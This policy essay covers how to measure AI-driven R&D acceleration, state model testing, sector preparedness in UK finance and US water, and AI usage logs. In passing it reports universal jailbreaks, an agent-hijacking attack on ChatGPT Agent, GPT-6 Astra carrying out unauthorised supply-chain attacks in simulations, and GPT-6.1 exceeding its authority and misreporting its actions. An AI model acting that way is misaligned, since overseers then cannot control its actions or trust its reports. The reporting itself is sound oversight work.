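Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, this means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, is rated at or above the level where Claude does large chunks under close human direction. By Anthropic's account, Claude does none of the measured work fully autonomously. The ratings use a scale from the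 research group Epoch AI, so other developers could use it too. For oversight, Anthropic proposed tracking how much of its agents' activity it monitors, how long review takes, and how often monitoring flags something.

These figures measure how widely Anthropic uses Claude, not how much faster it makes the research. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else sped up, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). If Claude instead doubled the speed of 90% of the work, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. Both are consistent with the published shares, and so is a speed-up close to zero if people spend the time they save checking Claude's output.

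System cards for Anthropic's models have also included estimates of the speed-up itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cites the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which put it at 1.5 times or more. About six weeks later, on 5 November 2026, the non-profit evaluator Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) published a higher outside estimate, concluding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times).

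Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. It supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, including test scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview employees, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation for the faster progress, and its best guess was that AI's own contribution accounted for much of it.

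METR also gave reasons why the figure might be too high. The faster progress might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, not to the messier ones that make up much of research. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent rise.

Even with these caveats, the internal data changed what an informed outsider should believe. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. Adding the unreleased models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made that argument much harder to defend. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's own team, specialists who had tested models for years, had not expected substantial acceleration, so less well-placed outsiders probably had little chance of getting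 it right.

Readers of the public report can't follow all of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted much of it. METR said the redactions covered some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement in which he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The risk of helping other companies go faster is a good reason to keep the details out of a public report, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a government body that can store them securely.

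Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants the government to have such details. In October 2026, it proposed that major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the federal government's relationship with developers, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

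In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had already described one way to do this, based on the reporting that US law requires of listed companies, which file accounts every quarter and announce major events within days. Developers would file a confidential report on the automation of their research each quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The duty would apply to any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

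The filings would focus on figures that an auditor can check, above all the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each area of research. Companies could include their own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that AI replaces, only as a supplement. They would also have to report in each filing the share of the AI's autonomous outputs that a person examined. ARI would judge human oversight partly by whether supervisors can stop an output before it is used in further research, and whether they have enough time to assess the volume of work properly.

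ARI prefers auditable figures, but the figures that are easiest to check aren't always the most informative. An agent that fails all night can use as much computing power as one that makes a discovery. METR's estimate is closer to what a policymaker wants to know, but its upper end is more than twice its lower end. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The trend would show whether progress was accelerating, but not whether AI was the reason. A regulator would probably need at least one measure of AI's share of the work and one of the pace of progress.

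Two other parts of ARI's plan look difficult. The first is deciding what counts as a material change. If AI's share of the work rises by one percentage point a week, no single week will stand out, though the quarterly filings would at least show the total increase. The second is public reporting. The public would see only aggregated reports and summaries of the information on safety and oversight, and with so few companies covered, the aggregates may have to be vague to hide each company's position.

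Some developers are moving in this direction without a law requiring it. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and OpenAI has said it will allow some form of embedded evaluator. The companies can still end these arrangements, which may make them hard to rely on.

### What state testers add

Developers employ skilled testers and get access to models first, so a state institute has to contribute something they lack, such as classified knowledge of threats. Suppose a model gives equally good advice on two steps in making a biological weapon, and every group that has tried to make one knows how to do the first step but keeps failing at the second. Advice on the first step adds little, but advice on the second could be disastrous. A developer's biologists may have no way of knowing which step has stopped these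 groups, but intelligence agencies sometimes know.

CAISI, the American testing institute, is set up to make this connection. Its agreements with developers allow classified testing, and it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts who regularly give feedback on its evaluations.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts these five companies as all the major American developers of advanced AI, though the list leaves out Meta. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and carry out joint research. CAISI's count of more than 40 completed evaluations doesn't show how thorough they were.

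State testers can also compare developers. Each company chooses its own tests and conditions, so readers can rarely compare two system cards fairly. AISI, the British institute, compares models' safeguards as well as their hacking abilities. It searches for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found one in every system it had tested, though some took far more effort than others. For biological misuse, its specialists needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. A developer that tested only its own model could learn that its safeguards can fail, but not whether they are weaker than other developers' safeguards.

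The third advantage is that a state institute loses no sales when a model does badly. This matters most for findings that could delay a launch, and for those that require further investigation once a first test has gone well.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's researchers at first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking an agent through the text it reads, the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

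AISI's more recent work on GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. It found that, in simulations, the model was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems depend on. OpenAI had announced the model's cybersecurity capabilities, while AISI measured its tendency to act without permission. Mint does not report whether OpenAI's own tests showed the same tendency. AISI stressed that these tests attacked no real systems, though one of its tests in July 2026 did affect a real software project.

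The published cases show that state testers sometimes find things that developers miss. There are too few cases to show how often this happens, because most of CAISI's evaluations are unpublished. The developer may also fix a problem before anyone else hears of it, which is good for safety but leaves no public record.

### Where state testing falls short

State testers depend on developers, who decide which models to hand over. Even when developers provide a model without safeguards, they do not include records of how their staff have used it. CAISI could therefore test whether a model can do AI research and still not know how much of a company's research the model does. CAISI also concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The main problem with GPT-6.1, a tendency to exceed its authority and misreport its actions, does not clearly belong to any of these categories.

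Testing time is also short. The White House's voluntary testing framework allows access up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News. By contrast, METR received data from Anthropic over 11 weeks to answer two questions about one company. Thirty days may be enough to run existing tests but leaves little time to design a new one if the results are odd. A test tied to the release date also comes late if the developer has already used the model internally for months.

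The legal position is weaker still. In May 2026, CAISI had no permanent basis in law and bills to give it one had not passed, according to Tom's Hardware. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had still passed no federal AI law by mid-October. The government does have some power over developers, and in June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But developers can decline to take part in testing, and the improvements that CAISI expects from its work are voluntary. The White House framework does not require anyone to publish the results or even name the companies that took part.

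A bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would address the gap in access. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track the extent to which AI systems develop their successors, and let federal evaluators request developers' internal figures on this. Evaluators would also need the resources to analyse those figures. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget.

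## Evidence on how prepared each sector is

Government testers can measure how often a model takes over a simulated company network. But the damage from a real attack also depends on sectoral preparedness, which is how well the company, others in its sector and their regulator could cope. Bengio and colleagues discuss the same subject for society as a whole and call it societal resilience.

Preparedness has five parts, which the table applies to a bank.

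| Part | Question | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Where could AI cause harm, through the bank's own systems or through attackers? | The bank has no list of the products in which its suppliers have embedded AI |
| Dependence on suppliers | Which outside companies does the bank need? | Payments, fraud checks and customer service all rely on one model |
| Safeguards | What stops a fault or an attack from doing harm? | Staff approve a system before launch and never test it again |
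| Fallback and recovery | What happens if the system fails anyway? | The bank has a plan for leaving its supplier but has never tried it |
| Regulator's skills and powers | Could the supervisor find all this out and act on it? | The supervisor can question the bank, but not the company that runs the model |

Preparedness is different from adoption, which is the share of organisations that use AI. Even a bank that uses no AI has to cope with attackers who use it, and heavy use doesn't mean a bank is unprepared, because it may have tested its fallbacks thoroughly.

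A sector's preparedness is also different from what some developers call preparedness. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, is a set of company rules about which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain level of ability. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, banks learned that the threat had grown, but not how fast they could restore a payment system after an attack. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that such policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect the response when prevention fails. They contain clear internal triggers for stricter safeguards, but no explicit plan for harm that spreads between fields, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures. A developer could write better plans, but it couldn't find out from its own offices whether the laboratory's backup procedures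 work.

### What a survey can show

Regulators usually start with a survey, because it is cheap and covers many firms at once. British financial regulators have run four on AI. The latest is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that took part, 86% used AI. Only 105 completed the full survey, and most of the detailed findings come from them, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

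Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of firms' AI systems, and 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning that a lot depended on them. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported with such providers. Among companies that sell access to models, the three largest accounted for 54%. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

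On safeguards, 94% of firms had a company-wide AI policy or standard. Checks before launch were much more common than monitoring afterwards. Firms also understood the systems they built far better than the ones they bought. For systems they had built, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for systems from suppliers. For highly material systems from suppliers, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

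British supervisors seem to want more than that. The Bank of England wrote to deposit-takers about its priorities for 2026, and the technology trade association techUK took the letter to mean that supplier assurances are no longer enough. Its *What the Bank of England's 2026 Letter Means for UK Tech Resilience* (2026) adds that firms must be able to show that important services would continue if a critical technology provider failed. The survey also covered firms that did not receive the letter, so it doesn't prove that banks are ignoring their supervisor, but the supervisor can use it to decide where to look.

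Firms' own AI agents appeared to expose them to only modest risk. Although 80% of the full respondents had deployed agents, most of these agents only made recommendations, and 2% of respondents (about two firms) had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. By contrast, 80% thought the hacking abilities of advanced AI would have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. For now, the firms seem to face more danger from other people's AI than from their own agents.

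These figures come from a voluntary survey (Whittaker, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), so firms with poor records may have stayed away. In 2024, 75% of respondents reported using AI, but the mix of firms and the scope of the questions have changed since then, so some of the apparent growth may come from those changes. Keeping the old questions would have made the trend clearer, but regulators would have learned less about newer developments such as agents.

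Averages across firms can also mislead. The ten respondents with the most AI systems had 43% of all systems in the survey, and the top ten accounted for 62% of the highly material ones. If those firms had weak fallbacks and every small firm had strong ones, the averages would look reassuring even though the financial system was at risk.

### Eight banks and one supplier

Concentration among AI suppliers creates a risk that no bank can find in its own records. Suppose that eight banks use AI to screen payments for fraud, and that each faces a 1% chance that its AI supplier fails on a given day. The chance that all eight are hit on the same day is 1% if they share a supplier, but only 0.01⁸, or 10⁻¹⁶, if they have separate suppliers that fail independently.

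The table also includes two intermediate arrangements. In one, all eight suppliers rely on the same cloud company. A failure of that cloud would stop all of them, and it accounts for 0.1 percentage points of each bank's 1% risk.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one bank loses its AI | Chance that all eight do |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent suppliers | 7.7% | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Eight suppliers on one cloud | 7.1% | About 0.1% |
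| Two independent suppliers, four banks each | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| One supplier | 1% | 1% |

In every row, each bank's own risk is 1% and the average number of banks affected is 0.08, so a bank that reported its risk honestly would give the same answer in all four cases. If the banks shared a supplier, there would be fewer days on which any of them was affected, and each has good reason to choose the market leader if the leader is more reliable. The supervisor has to care about the last column because customers of an affected bank can turn to another one unless all eight are affected at once.

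Counting suppliers can also miss a dependency they share. The eight suppliers on one cloud look diversified in the banks' contracts, but they are about ten trillion times more likely to fail together than if they were independent. A supervisor therefore has to ask about clouds as well as models. The host of a popular model could list its customers, but it would not know which of them could manage without the model for a day.

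The Bank of England and the FCA run a consortium on AI with people from industry. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' view that fast, autonomous systems with shared dependencies can fail in similar ways at different firms, even when the underlying models differ. Members also said that suppliers often change their models at short notice and that firms have little control over this. An update could therefore introduce the same fault at every customer at the same time.

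### Supervisory requests and inspections

A supervisor that wants to map these dependencies can require each bank to report them. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives British regulators broad powers to demand information from the firms they supervise. A mandatory request avoids the survey's problem of missing firms, and because the answers are confidential, a bank can name its suppliers and admit to weaknesses without informing rivals or attackers. But a bank can only report what it knows, so its answer will omit any model it hasn't noticed in a supplier's software.

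The United Kingdom's Critical Third Parties Regime lets the Bank of England and the FCA investigate companies outside finance that provide critical services to the sector, including AI and cloud providers, as Lewis Silkin's *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services* (2026) explains. The powers apply only to companies that the government designates. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, confirmed that the Treasury had designated none by 1 April, nearly a year and a half after the regulators published the final rules. She wrote that officials were still gathering the evidence they needed to decide.

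This is partly circular, since the regime would itself be a good source of evidence about suppliers. But the government doesn't need a complete picture to begin. The supervised firms can already say which cloud companies they could not easily replace, and the 2026 survey suggests they would often name the same few. Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained in April that the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Her complaint has merit. The Bank also expects important technology suppliers that haven't been designated to be resilient, as UK Finance's *Frontier AI implications financial stability* notes, but it has to rely mostly on what banks can get from them by contract.

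Inspections and other close supervision go deeper, because supervisors can compare a firm's documents with what its staff do. In October 2026, the FCA published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice. They drew on its supervision, its programmes for testing AI products with firms, and conversations with industry and consumer bodies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that when problems emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision.

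A survey that asks whether firms have an AI policy would probably miss those that deployed AI before writing one. A firm that launched a chatbot in March and wrote its policy in June could truthfully be among the 94% with a policy by the autumn. The FCA's 20 examples can't show how common the problem is either, because the FCA picked them as illustrations. A regulator could get a better estimate by inspecting a random sample of the firms that claimed to have a control. If it visited 30 of them and found the control working in 18, it would know that the survey figure greatly overstated how many firms had one that worked.

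### Stress tests and exercises

Unlike these methods, a stress test is meant to show how a firm or a whole market would cope in a crisis, by putting it through a scenario that the supervisor chooses.

Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee told the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to give up their "wait and see" approach and start AI-specific stress tests. The committee had opened an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025, and received 84 written submissions and correspondence from six major AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told the inquiry that a market stress test for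 AI would be valuable, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026).

Breeden rejected the "wait and see" description. She agreed that stress tests are useful but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank would instead include AI in several kinds of test it already runs or is developing.

One kind concerns the loss of a supplier. The Bank's 2026 stress test covers a global disruption to a cloud provider, according to CMS's *FCA* (2026), a law firm's digest of regulatory news. This resembles the case of the eight banks, and since most AI services run on a cloud, the results should provide some evidence about AI too. However, a test of AI dependence would also need a scenario in which a model stays online but gets worse, for instance because an update makes it miss one type of fraud. The bank may not notice this for weeks, whereas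 a cloud failure is obvious within minutes.

Britain has two penetration testing schemes for the financial sector, CBEST and STAR-FS. UK Finance reports that the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for both, especially attacks that disrupt many firms at once and leave them less time to respond. These tests give the best evidence about defences because the defenders have to respond to a simulated attack, but they are expensive and cover one firm at a time unless the regulator coordinates them.

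In a tabletop exercise, which is cheaper than testing the systems themselves, managers talk through a scenario and decide what they would do. A group of authorities and financial firms has published two severe but plausible scenarios for firms to rehearse, in which attackers use new AI technologies. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to shut down the payment system, but not whether the backup will start.

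The Bank is also working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI agents that trade in financial markets. They want to learn when the agents would "herd", all selling together and making a fall in prices worse. As with the risk of a shared supplier, no single firm can see the risk of herding, because selling early may be sensible for each agent on its own. The simulations' weakness is that they depend on guesses about how firms will instruct their agents.

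Mengesha also proposes a public registry of response plans. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts. This could catch problems that stress tests of individual banks would miss, for example if all eight banks plan to switch to the same second supplier but it has spare computing capacity for only two. Members of the Bank's consortium raised a similar concern, that concentrated computing capacity could limit how firms respond to a disruption.

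The obvious weakness is that a company can easily write a plan without acting on it. Mengesha suggests that companies put up bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act as promised, and that good plans earn benefits such as easier access to public contracts. He concedes that firms would probably resist filing anything precise because they like to keep their options open.

### American water systems

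Finance is unusual in having supervisors who can demand documents, visit firms and order tests. Water supply in the United States lacks some of this oversight. The country relies on Sector Risk Management Agencies for critical infrastructure, and Mengesha describes how they bring owners and operators together through permanent channels for sharing information. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is the agency for water, a sector with about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small.

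A small water utility that uses no AI would rank near the bottom of any survey of AI adoption. It could still be badly exposed to attackers who use AI if its control equipment is old and nobody on its staff works full-time on security. Most of the evidence on its preparedness would then have to come from someone who inspects the equipment.

In a March 2023 memorandum, the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, a federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. A 2018 law does require systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their electronic systems, but they only have to certify to the EPA that they have done the assessment, not submit it. The EPA therefore knows which utilities say they have assessed their risks,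 but mostly doesn't know what they found.

Some water plants are better prepared than large banks in one respect, because they can run their pumps and valves by hand, while a large bank cannot process its payments on paper. A water regulator that copied the Bank of England's questions about suppliers and exit plans would miss this. More useful questions would be how long a plant can run with its computers off and when its staff last tried it.

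### Are regulators up to the job?

British financial regulators have published much about their plans for AI. In January 2026, the government asked the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI. In their reply, they made AI a supervisory priority for the year, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The Bank is also trying out language models that extract data from documents and let supervisors query it in ordinary language.

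The FCA has a more pressing reason to automate, because in 2028 it will take on the supervision of 60,000 firms for money laundering. It is building AI tools to help. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA is also developing an agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report their market transactions. Such tools could let a small staff read far more than it does now. They also give the regulator first-hand experience of AI's failures, but they make it dependent on AI suppliers.

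Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee in October 2026 that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI. He acknowledged, however, that AI tools offering general financial information, rather than personal recommendations, fall outside regulation. This gap is large, since The Paypers reports that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest. The FCA can survey those investors, but it has much less power to examine the chatbots they use.

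Regulators also have incentives that could bias their findings. The government asked the Bank to report every year on how its supervision supports innovation and growth, which gives it a reason to find that things are going well. In defending the Bank's approach, Breeden pointed out that industry had welcomed it, but this is weak evidence because firms would probably welcome light rules whether or not the rules worked.

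A common objection to giving this work to sector regulators, that they lack the skill to ask the right questions, has some merit. At meetings the Bank of England held with firms in late 2025, several participants said that the traditional way of checking a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, would not work for complex AI. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records suggestions that firms should put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. A supervisor who still asked firms to explain a model's inner workings would learn little from the answer.

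Several proposals address how to build the missing skills. In UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute recommends special units inside regulators to monitor how AI systems behave, and libraries of past failures and their fixes. A regulator with few resources could start by naming a responsible official and collecting cases. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that public institutions track AI capabilities themselves and decide in advance which developments would trigger stricter controls. Nobody has tested either scheme as a whole.

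Setting triggers in advance seems sensible, but it would be wasteful for every regulator to measure capabilities separately. A water regulator needs somebody who can work out what AISI's results mean for a pumping station, but it does not need its own laboratory. The Bank already works with AISI on the risks that AI agents pose to financial stability.

The objection that regulators learn of new capabilities too late is harder to answer, and events in the spring of 2026 are a good test of it. On 1 April, Breeden wrote that financial firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though the risk could grow quickly. Anthropic launched Mythos the following week. According to Insurance Journal, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, suggested that the company might have discovered how to defeat cyber defences of every kind.

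The Financial Policy Committee had already named the changing cyber threat as one of its four concerns about AI a year earlier. Regulators also reacted fairly fast. The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued their joint statement on advanced AI in May, and the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concluded that recent advances had increased the risks to financial stability. But because the news came from a developer, neither a survey every two years nor an inspection of any bank could have warned them.

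How much this delay matters depends on what the regulator is measuring. The time a bank needs to rebuild its systems from backups is useful to know whichever model the attacker has, but other results go out of date. Suppose a bank takes 20 days to repair a newly published flaw, and attackers usually need 30 days to work out how to exploit it, so the bank has ten days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the bank is open to attack for 18 days, even though it repairs the flaw as quickly as before. A supervisor should therefore record what kind of attacker each test assumed, and repeat the test when state testers report that attackers could now do much better. In November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* noted that AI agents and openly available models had become more sophisticated since July, and the attackers in the Bank's 2027 test will need to reflect that.

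## Evidence on how AI is used: company logs and official surveys

Developers measure how people use AI by analysing the logs of their own products, while government statistics offices survey firms and households. The results can seem to contradict each other. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that work-related messages made up a falling share of consumer ChatGPT use from July 2024 to December 2025. Over the same period, a growing share of American businesses told the US Census Bureau that they used AI.

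Both trends can be real, because work use can grow while its share of total use shrinks. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that the work-related share of messages fell from 47% to 27% between June 2024 and June 2025. The number of work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million a day to 716 million, but personal messages grew eightfold. These figures also exclude accounts that companies buy for their staff.

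### Analysing conversations that nobody reads

People type medical worries and trade secrets into chatbots, so a developer that studies their conversations has to limit what its own researchers can see. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, did this in five steps:

1. They drew a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations and picked one message from each. They left out users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and anyone who had not logged in.
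2. A language model removed names and other identifying details.
3. A second model received each message together with the ten before it, because a message such as "10 more" means nothing on its own.
4. That model answered set questions, such as whether the message was likely to be part of somebody's job, and chose a topic from a list of 24.
5. The researchers saw only the labels, which they weighted to match the total volume of messages.

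To check the labels, they compared the model's choices with people's choices on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. They also published their prompts and the labels for 100,000 WildChat messages. Outsiders can therefore test the classifier, but not on private conversations, which may differ from those that users agree to share.

Chat logs don't record what users do for a living, so OpenAI had a vendor match the accounts of about 130,000 users with public information about their jobs and education. The matching took place in a data clean room, a system that runs approved calculations on two parties' data without showing either party the other's records. A committee of six of the researchers and the data partner had to approve each query, and no result could describe fewer than 100 users. If the sample contained 99 anaesthetists, they would be counted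 only in a broader group, such as medical professionals. The rule protects individuals, but it also hides small occupations that a regulator may care about, such as power grid operators.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of its model Claude, relies on a similar method. Anthropic produces many of the measures by asking Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts. Its Clio system, introduced in 2024, can also find topics that nobody listed in advance. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and the system discards groups that are too small. Clio is better for noticing new uses of AI, which a fixed list would put under "other", but a fixed list makes it easier to compare months. Chatterji and colleagues note that Anthropic also had people check 200 conversations to validate its method.

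### What the logs show

OpenAI now updates its figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), last updated in October, covers messages up to September 2026 from accounts that individuals manage. It excludes enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI says it probably underrepresents business and technical use. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of ChatGPT users at more than a billion. People were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task, rather than ask it for information.

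Anthropic sampled conversations from a single week in February for its March 2026 edition, but from every day for the June edition. The daily samples showed how much the choice of week can matter. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have overstated how often people ask Claude about tax, and the February sample missed the peak. The personal share of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products also rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

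The June edition also classifies conversations by what they produce. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of chat and Cowork conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. How much people delegated depended heavily on the product. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, where Claude works more independently. An ordinary survey could not measure this, because few people count their prompts.

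Logs can also correct impressions from public anecdotes. A 2025 ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders, compiled from Reddit, Quora and online articles, put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. People probably post about an intimate conversation with a chatbot more often than about a rewritten email. But at ChatGPT's June 2025 volume, 1.9% is about 50 million messages a day, so the small share alone isn't a reason for regulators to ignore this use.

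The main weakness of logs, as with AI triage, is that they rarely show what happened next. The most frequent use is also not always the most important. In November 2026, Anthropic published a study of 207,049 sessions of research use. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that the scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to research results.

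### One company's users are not everyone

Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the OpenAI study and about 33% of work-related Claude conversations in a 2025 Anthropic study. Part of the gap comes from comparing all messages with work conversations only. But even among ChatGPT's work messages, all technical help, including calculations and data analysis, accounted for just over 10% in July 2025. Most of the remaining gap is probably because the two products have different users.

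The trend within one product can also mislead. Technical help fell from 12% of all ChatGPT messages to around 5% in the year to July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers' interest in AI may have grown over this period, as they moved to coding agents and other tools outside ChatGPT.

A simple example shows how to correct for a developer's share of the market. Suppose that one developer serves 60% of users and 40% of their use is coding, while another serves the other 40% of users and 10% of theirs is coding. If all users are equally active, the true share of coding is

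0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%.

The first developer's logs alone would give 40%, and the second's would give 10%. A plain average would give 25%, which is closer but still wrong.

Coding's overall share also depends on whether market shares count users or messages. If the first developer's users each send twice as many messages as the second's, coding accounts for 32.5% of all messages, even though each developer's share of users is unchanged. If the two developers swap market shares, the true figure falls from 28% to 22%, but neither company sees a change in the coding share in its own logs.

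Such shifts do happen quickly. Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* cites estimates by the analytics firm Apptopia that Claude's share of daily users of AI apps rose from 1.4% in January 2026 to 14.9% in September, while ChatGPT's fell from 41.8% to 30.7%. Apptopia also found that more than 80% of users actively use only one chatbot. This limits double counting in companies' combined figures, but means one company's logs contain almost nothing about most of its rivals' customers.

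Developers' logs don't cover all use of their models. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft, which runs a model from the French developer Mistral on its own servers. Microsoft holds the records, though its customers may expect it to keep them private. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a company can run the model on its own hardware, and only that company has the logs. A government could ask a few large cloud companies for usage totals, but it could hardly collect them from thousands of small private hosts.

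### Asking businesses

A survey can reach those businesses whichever model they use and wherever it runs. Financial supervisors survey the firms they regulate, but a statistics office can cover the whole economy, as the US Census Bureau does with its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau has a sample of 1.2 million businesses and sends questions to 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business receives them every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

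The U.S. Census Bureau weights the survey answers to allow for businesses that don't respond. Because it has to publish so quickly, it does not edit the answers, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. If a firm misunderstands a question, its answer therefore stays in the data uncorrected.

Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker whose marketing manager wrote advertisements with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and the measured share of businesses using AI rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to uses the old question missed, in areas such as marketing, administration and finance. The new question is better, but its results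 can't be compared directly with earlier ones, which made it harder to measure how fast adoption was growing just as policymakers wanted to know.

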